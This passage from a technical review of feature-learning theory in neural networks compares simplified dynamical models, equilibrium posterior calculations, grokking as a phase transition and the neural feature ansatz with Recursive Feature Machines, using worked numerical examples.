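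The feature ODE closely predicted the loss curves in the linear and quadratic examples that Turnbull and colleagues show, and it predicted the learning times well across many linear targets. Quadratic targets in the high-variance coordinates deviated slightly from the predictions. Turnbull and colleagues report that the factor of √2 also appeared in the networks. They left out cubic targets because the predicted times were too long. With the numbers used above, a pure cubic would take about 58,000 units of time, but their runs of 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 covered only 1,000.

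The agreement was rougher on staircase targets. The loss fell in the predicted number of steps, at roughly the predicted times, but the steps were visible only when the input variances were very unequal. In the two-step experiment, the first variance was about 1,000 times the second. Each staircase experiment used a single random start. The feature ODE became less accurate when the variances were larger and the learning rate was smaller. The larger variances may be the cause, since a smaller learning rate should bring training closer to gradient flow.

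Turnbull and colleagues also tested the intermediate models on one linear target, one quadratic target and two staircase targets. The semi-frozen network and the polynomial model both followed the feature ODE, the polynomial model more closely. The doubtful step is therefore the first, which replaces the ordinary network with the semi-frozen one.

### When neurons specialize

A calculation for single neurons shows when this link holds. In a wide network with small inputs and output weights that start at zero, only the linear part of the activation function matters when the target is z₁. The equations for a neuron's outgoing weight and its incoming weight w from x₁ are then linear, and w grows by the same factor in every neuron. The averages over neurons obey the feature ODE exactly, so in this case the agreement follows from the network's equations.

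For a pure quadratic target, the quadratic part of the activation function matters instead, and growth depends on where a neuron starts. If the error stayed at its starting value and the second derivative of φ is one, a neuron's weights would run off to infinity at the time

π/(2γ|w(0)|).

With γ = 0.01, a neuron that starts at the typical size of 0.1 diverges at time 1,571, and one that starts at 0.2 diverges at time 785. About 5 per cent of Gaussian starting weights have a size of at least 0.2. The feature ODE replaces this range of times with a single value, 1,111. In a real network, the error shrinks and the activation function stops being quadratic before any weight gets very large, but the neurons with the largest starting weights still grow faster than the others.

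Turnbull and colleagues saw this kind of separation on a target made of pure quadratics in two coordinates. About 500 of roughly 8,000 neurons developed pre-activation variances orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The loss fell earlier than predicted, and the entries of WᵀW stayed below their predicted values. A semi-frozen network, whose neurons can't grow individually, had no such group and followed the feature ODE on the same target. This is good evidence that specialization caused the prediction error.

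In a network trained on z₁ + z₁z₂, the neurons specialized only mildly, and the feature ODE still captured the steps in the loss. But in modular addition, the way neurons divide among Fourier frequencies is a large part of what a theory should explain, and a model without neurons can't represent it.

### Skills supplied in advance

Another simplified model starts with the finished features and describes only how strongly the network uses them. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) use it in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* to predict when a network learns each of a series of skills. In their task, multitask sparse parity, each input has a set of control bits that select one of several skills, followed by 32 further bits. Each skill is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of these 32 is even or odd. Skill k appears in a fraction pₖ ∝ k^(−(1+q))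 of the examples, so higher-numbered skills are rarer.

Let gₖ(x) be the correct answer, +1 or −1, when the input selects skill k, and zero otherwise. The target is S·Σₖ gₖ(x), where S is a constant, and the model is

f(x) = Σₖ aₖbₖgₖ(x).

Training changes only aₖ and bₖ. No input involves two skills, so the skills don't interact. Each strength uₖ = aₖbₖ obeys the two-weight equation at a speed proportional to pₖ, so the time to learn skill k grows as k^(1+q). With q = 0.6, the second skill takes about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth takes about 13 times as long. The loss after training for time t comes mostly from skills not yet learned and falls as t^(−q/(1+q)), which is t^(−0.375) for q = 0.6.

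A real network has to discover each function gₖ, which takes extra time. Nam and colleagues account for this by slowing the equation down by a constant factor:

duₖ/dt = 2 · (pₖ/22) · uₖ(S − uₖ).

The value 22 came from fitting a network trained on a single skill. With this value fixed, the equation predicted when a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units would acquire each of five skills. Taking the constant from a separate run is better than fitting it to all five curves. But the constant also accounts for all the difficulty of finding a parity function, and the model offers no way to calculate it.

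Similar adjustments cover limited data and limited width. If a skill needs 800 examples and the training set contains only d of them, the predicted strength is

S · (1 − √(1 − d/800)),

or 29 per cent of the target for 400 examples. If a skill needs four hidden units, a network with ten units should learn the two most frequent skills and half of the third. The 800 and the 4 also come from fits to a network with one skill.

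The model's errors come from what it leaves out. Real networks started to learn each skill at about the predicted time but took longer to finish, because several hidden units contribute to a skill and grow at different speeds. Networks trained on very few examples of a skill learned less of it than predicted, and narrow networks gave results that varied a lot between runs. In a transformer trained with q = 0.9, the learning times grew in proportion to k^1.9, as predicted. This supports the scaling with frequency but not the constant 22, which is specific to the two-layer network.

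Nam explains why a model with fixed, separate features can imitate a network whose features are neither fixed nor separate. If frequent skills develop much faster than rare ones, the network learns them in sequence, which limits interference between them. However, the relative gap between learning times shrinks for rarer skills. With q = 0.6, the fifth skill takes only 1.4 times as long as the fourth, and the hundredth takes only 1.02 times as long as the ninety-ninth. The explanation is therefore less convincing for a long list of skills than for the five in the experiment.

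### Replacing the training examples

*Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program Across Diverse Models* (Li and Lin, 2025) simplifies the training data as well as the network. Its models have the form f(x) = ⟨Φ(x), β⟩, where gradient descent trains both the readout β and some parameters inside the feature map Φ. Deep polynomial regression is a model of this form. In the simplest version, Φ consists of fixed basis functions eⱼ with trainable weights aⱼ, so the model's coefficient on eⱼ is aⱼβⱼ.

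As in diagonal linear networks, ordinary training on n examples couples these coefficients through chance correlations in the sample. Li and Lin therefore use a sequence model, which replaces the sample with one noisy measurement of each target coefficient:

zⱼ = f*ⱼ + noise of variance σ²/n.

Each product aⱼβⱼ then follows the two-weight equation with target zⱼ. Large coefficients grow first, so if training stops at the right time, the model has learned the signal but little of the noise.

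To judge the learned features, Li and Lin define a feature error measure. For basis functions with squared weights λⱼ = aⱼ², a threshold δ and a noise level ε², it is

(number of j with λⱼ ≥ δ) · ε² + Σ (f*ⱼ)² over all j with λⱼ < δ.

The error has a further term if the basis can't represent the whole target. Suppose the target consists of the fiftieth basis function with a coefficient of one, and ε² = 0.01. A fixed feature map whose weights decrease with j has to include the first 50 functions to reach the right one, which gives an error of 0.5. If training makes the fiftieth weight the largest, the best threshold keeps only that function, and the error is 0.01.

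Li and Lin show that this measure falls during training in several models, including linear regression and targets that depend on a few directions. It falls steadily in some models and in phases in others. For fixed features, earlier work proves that the sequence model has nearly the same error as training on a large sample. Li and Lin hypothesize that the same holds for trained features. Simulations support this hypothesis, since the gap shrank as n grew, as long as training didn't run too long.

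### The distance between two inputs

Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, look for equations that apply to many architectures. They split a deep network at one hidden layer, so that the first part maps an input to its hidden activations and the second maps those activations to an output. If two inputs have similar hidden activations, each part is approximately linear between them. They then replace all the details of the architecture with the assumption that gradient descent acts directly on these two linear maps, with effective learning rates r_h for the first and r_y for the second.

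Let X and Y be the squared distances between the two inputs and between their target outputs. Let H be the squared distance between their hidden activations and P the squared distance between the network's outputs. A third variable w is P minus the inner product of the actual and the desired output differences. If the hidden activations move directly together or apart without rotating, the equations close:

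dH/dt = −r_h X w,

dP/dt = −w (r_y H + r_h X P/H),

dw/dt = −½ r_y H (3w − P + Y) − ½ r_h X w (P + w)/H.

When the outputs are too close together, w is negative and the hidden activations move apart. H comes directly from the feature kernel, as the sum of two diagonal entries minus twice the entry for the pair, so this model tracks a small piece of that kernel. For small initial weights, the final value is

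H = √((r_h/r_y) · X · Y).

Doubling the distance between two inputs' labels makes the distance between their hidden activations about 41 per cent larger, and two inputs with the same label end up with the same hidden activations. When the initial weights are large, H depends on their random values and on the inputs, as in the lazy regime.

Their standard network had 20 layers of 500 units. They trained it on two data points, along with ten variants that included convolutional networks, networks with skip connections and networks with several activation functions. After they fitted r_h and r_y, the equations matched the curves for H, P and w well for every network. Predicting the loss required a third fitted rate. In a stricter test, they fitted the rates at one pair of distances, averaged them over 50 runs, and used the formula to predict the final H for other inputs and labels.

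With more than two examples, the results were mixed. The XOR task has four inputs and two labels, with equal labels on opposite corners of a square. Using the rates from the two-point experiments, the formula correctly predicted that a 20-layer network would merge both pairs with equal labels. A two-layer network merged only one pair. On MNIST, the correlation between predicted and measured distances was 0.70, but it fell to 0.51 when pairs of images of the same digit were excluded. Much of the agreement therefore came from same-digit images moving together. The equations were also accurate only in the second half of the 20-layer network, where the hidden activations start close together. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the equations to larger data sets.

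### Agreement without a derivation

All these stand-ins contain two trainable factors that multiply each other, so from a small start they tend to produce a plateau followed by a rapid rise. Matching that shape is weak evidence, especially after fitting a time constant. A prediction for a new setting with the constants held fixed says more:

| Stand-in | Fitted constants | Prediction without refitting |
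|---|---|---|
| Feature ODE | None in the equations; one factor set by hand in the link to real networks | Learning times, including the ratio √2 |
| Multilinear skill model | One for each resource: 22 for time, 800 for data, 4 for width | Order and timing of five skills |
| Equations for pairs | Two, plus one for the loss | Final distances for new inputs and labels |

The feature ODE does best by this criterion, but it needs the target's Hermite terms, written in coordinates that training doesn't have to rotate. The skill model needs the skills themselves. The equations for pairs need only the inputs and labels, but they describe only two examples at a time.

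A derivation would also show in advance where a simpler model should stop matching the network. For example, researchers can check the criterion for lazy training before a run starts. They found the limits of these simpler models through experiments on particular tasks, such as training a two-layer network on XOR, and an untested task could reveal another limit. The University of Basel's *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* is even further from a derivation, since it uses a mechanical model to reproduce how noise and nonlinearity affect which layers learn most.

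A simpler model can match a network's loss without matching its features. Late in training on z₁ + z₁z₂, the network's weight on the second coordinate drifted above the value from the feature ODE, although the two loss curves still showed the same staircase. Testing a simpler model therefore requires comparing its predicted features with the network's, as Turnbull and colleagues did for three targets.

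## Predicting the learned features without following the path

If training includes the right kind of noise, a researcher can calculate the final features without following the training path. Noisy gradient descent with weight decay never settles on one set of weights, but if it runs long enough, the probability distribution over weights stops changing and has a short formula.

### The equilibrium distribution

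Adding weight decay and noise to gradient flow gives

dθ = −(∇L + λθ) dt + √(2T) dB.

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, dB stands for independent Gaussian kicks to every weight, and the temperature T sets the size of the kicks. In the long run, the weights have the probability density

p(θ) ∝ e^(−λ|θ|²/2T) · e^(−L(θ)/T).

The first factor is a Gaussian with variance T/λ for each weight, which describes an untrained random network. The second is larger for weights that fit the data better. For squared loss, Bayes' rule gives the same formula if one assumes, before seeing the data, that the weights are Gaussian and the labels have noise of variance T. Researchers therefore call the random network's distribution the prior and the trained network's distribution the posterior.

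The formula is exact only when the steps are very small, the noise is equally strong in all directions, and training time is unlimited. If the data don't constrain a weight, the effect of its starting value takes a time of about 1/λ to fade. With T = 0.0001 and a prior variance of one, that is 10,000 units of time, or a million steps at a learning rate of 0.01. In ordinary training, the noise comes from the random choice of examples. Huang and Deng point out that this noise depends on the weights and the data, so training need not reach this kind of equilibrium.

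The formula contains neither the training time nor the starting weights, so it can't predict the order in which features appear, the length of a plateau or the effect of stopping early. It therefore fails the third of the four tests by design. It still describes a distribution over all the weights at once, so theorists need further simplifications to calculate the learned features from it.

The simplest case is an infinitely wide network whose output sum is divided by √n. The hidden weights keep their prior distribution, and the average trained network is a kernel method whose kernel stays fixed at the initial feature kernel, not the NTK. This limit is the neural network Gaussian process. The rest of this section covers departures from it.

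### A kernel that changes only in size

Take a two-layer linear network, f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ·x, with a prior variance of 1 for each aᵢ and 1/d for each entry of wᵢ. For fixed outgoing weights, the output is a sum of Gaussian variables, and its values at two inputs have covariance

Q · K₀(x, x′),  with K₀(x, x′) = x·x′/d and Q = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ².

Averaging over the incoming weights has thus reduced the network to a fixed kernel and a single unknown number, Q. At infinite width Q is 1. At finite width the data change it. With P training examples, P no larger than d, and almost no noise, the most probable value solves

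Q² − (1 − P/n)·Q − (P/n)·ρ = 0,  ρ = yᵀK₀⁻¹y / P,

where y lists the labels. The number ρ compares the labels with what a random network would typically produce. If they are typical, ρ = 1 and Q stays at 1. With half as many examples as hidden units and ρ = 4, Q rises to about 1.69.

Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky solved deep linear networks along these lines in 2021, averaging over one layer at a time from the output backwards, with each layer rescaling the kernel. Rosalba Pacelli and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of examples. According to the literature review in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025), their equations have two unknowns per layer and reproduce the test errors of noisily trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A later version by Paolo Baglioni and colleagues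 has only one unknown for the whole network.

These calculations are short, but they give little information about features. The average prediction is

f(x) = K₀(x, ·) (K₀ + (T/Q)·I)⁻¹ y,

so raising Q has the same effect as lowering the noise. If T is zero, Q drops out of the average prediction altogether and affects only the spread between trained networks. No input direction gains on any other. The agreement on image data is partly a sign of how little these networks depend on learned features, since Göring and colleagues note that researchers don't expect strong feature learning from fully connected networks on such data. Convolutional networks need more than a scale factor. R. Aiudi and colleagues found that training reweights the correlations between pairs of image patches, which gives a matrix of unknowns instead of one number.

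### A kernel that changes in shape

The features in the linear network do change direction, although the calculation with Q hides this. To see it, one can average over the outgoing weights first and keep the hidden units. The limit is cleanest with the 1/n output scaling and a noise variance of T/n. As n grows, the hidden units become independent of each other, and the list h of one unit's pre-activations on the training inputs has the probability

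p(h) ∝ exp( −½ hᵀK₀⁻¹h + ½ (Σⱼ rⱼ φ(hⱼ))² ),  rⱼ = (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))/T.

The first term is the prior. The second makes a unit more likely if its activations correlate, positively or negatively, with the remaining errors. The feature kernel Φ(x, x′) is the average of φ(h(x))φ(h(x′)) over this distribution, and the output is f(x) = Σⱼ Φ(x, xⱼ) rⱼ. As in dynamical mean-field theory, a solver has to iterate until the units and the errors are consistent with each other, but here the kernels don't depend on training time.

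Combining the last two formulas gives r = (Φ + T·I)⁻¹y. The trained network is therefore again a kernel method, but with a kernel that depends on the labels. Clarissa Lauditi, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan (2025) call this an adaptive kernel predictor. They derive it for deep networks in two settings, the equilibrium described here and the end point of gradient flow with weight decay. Deep linear networks have exact solutions, while nonlinear ones need a numerical solver. Göring and colleagues report close agreement with trained networks on synthetic data and on CIFAR tasks.

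Inbar Seroussi, Gadi Naveh and Zohar Ringel had earlier introduced a more approximate version, usually called kernel adaptation. It keeps the pre-activations Gaussian but lets their covariance change, and it requires the kernel to be consistent with the units that produce it. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) explain in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* that this method expands around the self-consistent average kernel and keeps the first-order effects of its fluctuations.

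For some years the two pictures seemed to compete, one with a kernel that only grows and the other with a kernel that turns towards the task. In a linear network one can check that they agree. With φ(h) = h, the distribution above is exactly Gaussian, and its covariance is

Φ(x, x′) = K₀(x, x′) + f(x)f(x′)/Q,  Q = 1/(1 − rᵀK₀r).

The feature kernel has gained one new direction, the learned function itself. Substituting this kernel into the prediction gives

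f(x) = Q·K₀(x, ·) (Q·K₀ + T·I)⁻¹ y,

which is the prediction of a kernel that has only been rescaled by Q. The change of shape is real, and anyone who inspects the hidden units will see it, but the average output of a linear network doesn't reveal it. Noa Rubin, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues reached this conclusion in *From Kernels to Features* (2025), which treats both output scalings in one theory. In a nonlinear network the equivalence breaks down, because the activation function turns a strengthened direction into strengthened squares and cubes of that direction.

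The same formulas show how far equilibrium features can differ from those of gradient flow. For the very wide network of two-weight units with richness γ₀, target slope 1 and vanishing noise, the final feature kernel solves Φ² − Φ = γ₀². Its value is 1.62 for γ₀ = 1 and 10.51 for γ₀ = 10, compared with 1.41 and 10.05 under gradient flow. The distribution of units also has a different shape. At γ₀ = 10, it keeps about 70% of its initial width across the line a = w, compared with about 20% under gradient flow. The equilibrium calculation therefore roughly predicts how much the feature grows without following the path, but it can't replace following the path in general.

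### One representative neuron

Göring and colleagues aim for the simplest theory of this kind that still describes feature learning in a finite network. They start from the posterior of a two-layer network f(x) = c·Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x), where c is the output multiplier. The squared error in the exponent contains a product of activations for every pair of neurons, so no neuron's distribution can be worked out separately. Mean-field theory replaces the other neurons with their average output f̄(x). With prior variances of 1 for a and 1/d for the entries of w, this leaves a distribution for a single neuron:

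−ln p(w, a) = a²/2 + d|w|²/2 + (c²a²/2T)·⟨φ(w·x)²⟩ − (c/T)·⟨aφ(w·x)·(y − f̄)⟩.

Angle brackets around functions of x denote averages over the training inputs. The first two terms come from weight decay, and the third penalizes large activations. The last term contains the average product of the neuron's output and the residual, which is the utility from Alternating Gradient Flows. Here it determines how probable a given set of weights is rather than how fast a unit grows.

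The average output needs a description too. They expand it in a set of perpendicular basis functions χ_A(x), with f̄ = Σ_A m_A χ_A. The feature coefficient m_A says how much of χ_A the network has learned, and it has to agree with the neuron's own distribution:

m_A = n·c·⟨a · J_A(w)⟩,  J_A(w) = average of φ(w·x)χ_A(x) over inputs.

The solution comes from a fixed-point iteration:

1. Draw a large sample of neurons from the prior.
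2. Compute their average output and the residual on the training examples.
3. Hold the residual fixed and run noisy gradient descent on each neuron separately.
4. Recompute the output from the new neurons, and return to step 2 until it stops changing.

Running this procedure on a computer looks a lot like training a network, but the procedure's equations are simple enough to analyse by hand.

The test task is sparse parity. The input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them, so the target is itself a basis function and one coefficient m is enough. The loss is half the mean squared error. Because it averages over examples, adding more makes the measured correlations more reliable without strengthening the data term relative to the weight decay.

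With unlimited data, the theory predicts a transition at a critical noise level. Suppose that a ReLU neuron has weight v on each of the k relevant inputs and zero on the rest. Its correlation with the target is then D·v and its average squared activation is C·v², where D and C depend only on k. Averaging over a and expanding for small v gives

−ln p = constant + ½v² · [ dk + c²C/T − c²D²/T² ].

When the noise is strong, the bracket is positive and the most probable weight is zero. As T falls, the last term, which comes from the target, grows fastest. Once the bracket turns negative, neurons move away from zero and m begins to rise. For k = 4, counting the combinations of signs gives D = −1/4 and C = 2. With 35 inputs, 512 neurons and c = 1/√n, the critical temperature is about 0.0009. For k = 3, D is zero and there is no transition, which is correct because a ReLU network without biases can't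 represent the product of three signs. The calculation ignores random weights on the irrelevant inputs, so the numerical threshold is only approximate.

In a noisily trained network of this size, m did stay near zero up to a critical number of examples and then rose abruptly. The mean-field theory roughly predicted that number, while the frozen kernel gave only a smooth rise. Past the transition, however, the test error the theory predicted fell much more slowly than the network's.

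The reason was visible in the weights. Only 9 of the 512 trained neurons had become strongly correlated with the target, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs. Göring and colleagues attribute this to feedback between neurons. All neurons are trained on the same residual, but one that happens to be better aligned gets a larger gradient and improves further. This shrinks the residual for the other neurons, and weight decay then shrinks their weights. The mean-field theory weakens this competition because it draws every neuron from one distribution that responds to an average.

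Restoring the interactions would make the theory intractable again, so they imitate the effect. Each input coordinate j gets its own weight penalty ρⱼ in place of the common value d, shared by all neurons and updated along with m. For wide networks the update is close to

ρⱼ = 1/⟨wⱼ²⟩.

When the weights on an input grow, their penalty falls and they grow more, while the penalty on irrelevant inputs stays high. Statisticians call this automatic relevance determination. It adds only d unknowns, one for each input. With this addition, the theory closely matched the position and sharpness of the transition as the noise and the number of examples varied, and it reproduced a range of noise levels where more noise reduced the number of examples needed. Göring and colleagues also prove that if the relevant weights are already slightly larger than the others, the critical temperature no longer shrinks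 as 1/√d. For 35 inputs, this raises the critical temperature about sixfold.

The match is impressive for such a small theory, but the extra penalties are not part of the network, because real weight decay treats all inputs alike. The method also depends on the choice of coordinates, since no single penalty can pick out a target direction that is spread over all the inputs. A network with independent Gaussian inputs, by contrast, learns a target equally well however its direction is rotated. In the one experiment on a single-index target, the direction involved only two of 18 coordinates. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work best on sparse tasks, and they leave open the case of deeper networks.

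### Counting the cost of a feature

Rubin and colleagues give up more detail to cover more architectures. They predict only how the number of examples needed for learning grows with the input dimension and the widths, ignoring constant factors, and which pattern of features appears with that many examples.

Their starting point is a bound. Let A be the alignment, the overlap of the network's output with the target, scaled so that A = 1 means full agreement. The loss is now a sum over the P examples. Since e^(−L/T) is never more than one, the posterior probability of good alignment is at most the prior probability divided by the normalizing constant. That constant is at least e^(−Pε/2T), where ε is the average squared error of a random network on one example. Learning is therefore likely only if

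P ≳ (2T/ε)·E,  E = −ln(probability that a random network is well aligned).

If one random network in e^1000 solves the task, equilibrium learning needs at least on the order of a thousand examples. The bound doesn't guarantee that more examples will be enough, and it becomes useless as T goes to zero.

The problem is to find the most probable way for a random network to compute the target. In one example, the network has two layers, with d Gaussian inputs and n hidden units whose activation function is the error function. The target is the cubic Hermite polynomial z³ − 3z, where z = b·x is a single projection of the input. The incoming weights have prior variance 1/d and the outgoing weights have prior variance 1/n. Three patterns of weights could be the most probable.

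If the hidden units do not change, the overlap of a random network with a cubic target is roughly Gaussian, with a variance of order 1/d³. The negative log probability of an overlap of one is then of order d³.

**All units lean slightly towards b.** Increasing the variance of every unit's weight along b by a factor G adds about nG to the total. The overlap with the cubic target then has a variance of order (G/d)³, which adds a second term of (d/G)³. The minimum of nG + (d/G)³ over G is of order (nd)^(3/4).

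**A few units specialize.** Suppose that M units point along b with weights of length one. A Gaussian weight of variance 1/d reaches the value one with a cost of d/2, so these units cost Md/2. Together they must produce an output of order one, which takes outgoing weights of about 1/M each. The cost of those is M·(n/2)·(1/M²) = n/(2M). The total,

Md/2 + n/(2M),

is smallest at M = √(n/d), where it equals √(nd).

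For n = d = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the three values are a billion, about 32,000 and 1,000. Specialization has the lowest value, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d if the width does too, compared with about d² for online learning of the same target. The lazy pattern has the lowest value only when the width exceeds d⁵. In experiments, the number of examples needed did grow in proportion to d, and the number of specialized units followed √(n/d) as the width increased.

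Rubin and colleagues also recover a known result for convolutional networks with non-overlapping patches, where the number of examples required grows as d^(3/4). For ReLU networks learning the parity of two coordinates, the scaling argument doesn't determine whether a few large units or many small ones will form. A ReLU unit's output doesn't level off as the unit grows, so one unit of length μ has the same effect as μ² units of length one, with the same total penalty. Trained networks formed a few large units, whose size grew as (n/d)^(1/4), as predicted for this pattern.

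### Three layers and attention heads

The same accounting applies to deeper networks if one knows how a feature in one layer changes the kernel of the next. Rubin and colleagues use simple rules for this. If M of n units specialize on a feature, the next layer's kernel gains a spike of height M/n along the activated feature. If a layer strengthens a feature by a factor G, the m-th power of that feature becomes G^m times easier to express. They support these rules with plausibility arguments and numerical checks but do not prove them.

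For a network with two hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂ and the same cubic target, the candidates are:

| First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Cost to minimize | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | d³ | d³ |
| Unchanged | M₂ units learn b·x | M₂d + n₂/M₂ | √(n₂d) |
| M₁ units learn b·x | All units carry a little of the target | M₁d + n₁β/M₁ + n₂/β | (n₁n₂d)^(1/3) |

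In the last row, β is the total squared strength of the target in the second layer. If both widths are proportional to d, the last two patterns both need a number of examples proportional to d, so their exponents are the same. But only the last pattern needs more examples as the first layer widens. The two patterns need the same number of examples near n₁ = √(n₂d), up to a constant. Wide first layers should therefore stay close to random, and feature learning should happen mainly in the second layer.

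Trained networks showed this switch. As n₁ grew with everything else fixed, the number of specialized units in the first layer initially followed the predicted (n₁/d)^(1/3). At larger n₁, specialization moved to the second layer, and the first layer's weights returned to near random. Few other short calculations, if any, seem to predict which layer of a nonlinear network will learn a feature.

The attention example has H heads, a context of L tokens and d numbers per token. The target is a cubic function that combines one coordinate of one token with two coordinates of another. If the attention weights stay random, the number of examples needed is of order Ld³. If the heads specialize on the relevant pairs of coordinates, it is of order √(HLd³), which is smaller for any realistic number of heads. With specialization, a context four times as long should therefore need twice as many examples,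 whereas lazy learning would need four times as many. When Rubin and colleagues plotted alignment against P/√(Ld³), the curves for different context lengths overlapped.

Making these predictions doesn't require a solver, but someone has to propose the candidate patterns, and the method can only pick the most favorable of them. It can't yet handle networks that pack several interacting features into the same units.

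### Grokking as a phase transition

Grokking is a natural test for equilibrium theories because its late jump in test accuracy looks abrupt. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2024), Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel applied kernel adaptation to grokking with a cubic target and modular addition. A first-order transition, like freezing, takes a system directly from one state to a clearly different one, and the two states can coexist.

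The cubic example is simple enough to check by hand. For error-function units, the more exact calculation that Rubin and colleagues use to test their scaling argument gives the overlap β between a unit's weights and the target direction a probability proportional to e^(−dS/2), with

S(β) = β² − g·(β²/(3 + 2β²))³.

The strength of the target's pull is measured by g. When g is small, the only minimum of S is at β = 0. A second minimum appears at g = 64, and at g = 81 it is as deep as the first and lies at β = √3 ≈ 1.73. Units have no stable position between the two minima. The state at zero stays stable, unlike in the sparse-parity calculation, because the cubic target's pull grows as β⁶ near zero, which is too weak there to overcome weight decay.

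Only some units cross over, because each one that does reduces the remaining error and so lowers g. This keeps the layer near the point where both states are equally probable, with a few specialized units and many nearly random ones, like ice floating in water. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel describe the network after grokking as being in such a mixed state.

This accounts for the sharp difference between the features before and after grokking, but an equilibrium transition happens as the amount of data changes, while grokking happens over time with the data fixed. The barrier between the two minima may connect them. At g = 81 the barrier in dS/2 is about 0.19d, so with 100 inputs a unit is roughly e^19, or a hundred million, times less likely to be at the top of the barrier than at the minimum near zero. A network could therefore fit its training data with nearly random features long before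 the first unit crosses the barrier. The length of the delay depends on the dynamics, which the equilibrium formula leaves out. Barriers of this kind also can't be the only cause of grokking, since diagonal linear networks show it under weight decay with no noise to carry them over a barrier.

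## Empirical formulas for the learned weights

The methods so far derive the features from a model of training. Researchers can also measure the weights of many trained networks and look for a formula that fits them. The best-known such formula is the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). Simon and colleagues list it with scaling laws among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which they compare to Hooke's and Ohm's laws in physics.

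### The neural feature ansatz

The ansatz comes from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. It relates two matrices computed for a layer of a trained network. The first is the neural feature matrix WᵀW, where W holds the layer's incoming weights. If the layer's input moves by a small step z, the pre-activations move by Wz, whose squared length is zᵀWᵀWz. WᵀW therefore shows which input directions the layer amplifies. It doesn't show which unit responds to which direction, because rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves it unchanged.

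The second matrix is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

AGOP = (1/N) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ.

The AGOP uses gradients with respect to the layer's input, whereas the NTK uses gradients with respect to the weights. zᵀ(AGOP)z is the average squared rate at which the network's output changes along z, so the AGOP shows which input directions affect the output most on average. For a network with several outputs, the AGOP is the sum of the matrices for each output.

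According to the ansatz,

WᵀW ∝ AGOP^α

in every layer of a trained network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues originally used α = 1, but later work mostly uses α = ½.

Suppose a network has two independent inputs of variance one and learns the target 4x₁. Its gradient is (4, 0) everywhere, so the AGOP has 16 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A two-layer linear network trained from very small weights ends with equal layers whose product is aw = 4, so WᵀW has w² = 4 in the same corner and zeros elsewhere. The two matrices are therefore proportional. A wide lazy network that learns the same function has the same AGOP, but its WᵀW stays close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as lists of numbers, is then 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and it would be 0.1 with 100 inputs.

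This example can't determine α, because a matrix with one nonzero entry is proportional to all its powers. If the network has a second output with target x₂, the AGOP has 16 and 1 on its diagonal, and WᵀW has 4 and 1, so α must be ½.

### Measured correlations

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks to recognize attributes such as a smile or a necktie in photographs of faces. The correlation between the first layer's two matrices ranged from 0.970 to 0.998 across four of these tasks. For networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 small tables of data, the median correlations were above 0.85. In a narrower network trained on the face images, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in layers two to five.

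In the experiments on tabular data, Radhakrishnan and colleagues initialized the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. The correlations therefore apply only to the change in the weights and exclude the random initial part, which the ansatz can't explain. They also found higher correlations in narrower networks and those with smaller initial weights, as one would expect if the ansatz describes rich training.

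For convolutional layers, the AGOP averages over image patches as well as examples, and for attention layers it averages over token positions. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured both kinds of layer, using the convolutional network VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-style language model on Shakespeare. They started from large weights and computed the correlation with and without subtracting the initial weights. Subtracting them consistently gave a higher correlation, especially early in training and in deeper layers. In most of their experiments, the two correlations converged late in training, when the learned part of the weights had become much larger than the initial part.

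A correlation of 0.9 can mean very little without a comparison to the untrained network, because two matrices with large positive diagonals are similar even if they have little else in common. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.915 before training and 1.000 after, for a network with five linear layers and α = 1/5.

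The matrices can still help identify which inputs a particular network relies on. One of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' networks detected lipstick with about 91 per cent accuracy, but the largest diagonal entries of both matrices belonged to pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in all test images with those of one person reduced accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, whereas replacing the eyes reduced it by 27. This analysis explains a network after training, but predicting its features in advance requires finding the AGOP without the trained network.

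### Recursive Feature Machines

The AGOP requires only a differentiable function, which need not be a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use this to learn features with a kernel method, in an algorithm they call the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It uses a kernel that contains an adjustable matrix M, such as

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−γ √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))),

where γ is a constant. M plays the part of WᵀW, since it determines how much a difference along each input direction counts. The algorithm is:

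1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Fit the training data by kernel regression with K_M, which amounts to solving a system of linear equations.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function.
4. Replace M by the AGOP, or by a power of it, and return to step 2.

The first fit uses fixed features, but its gradients already contain information about the target. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the AGOP of a learned function resembles the target's AGOP after surprisingly few examples. Once M has shrunk the irrelevant directions, the next fit and its gradients are better.

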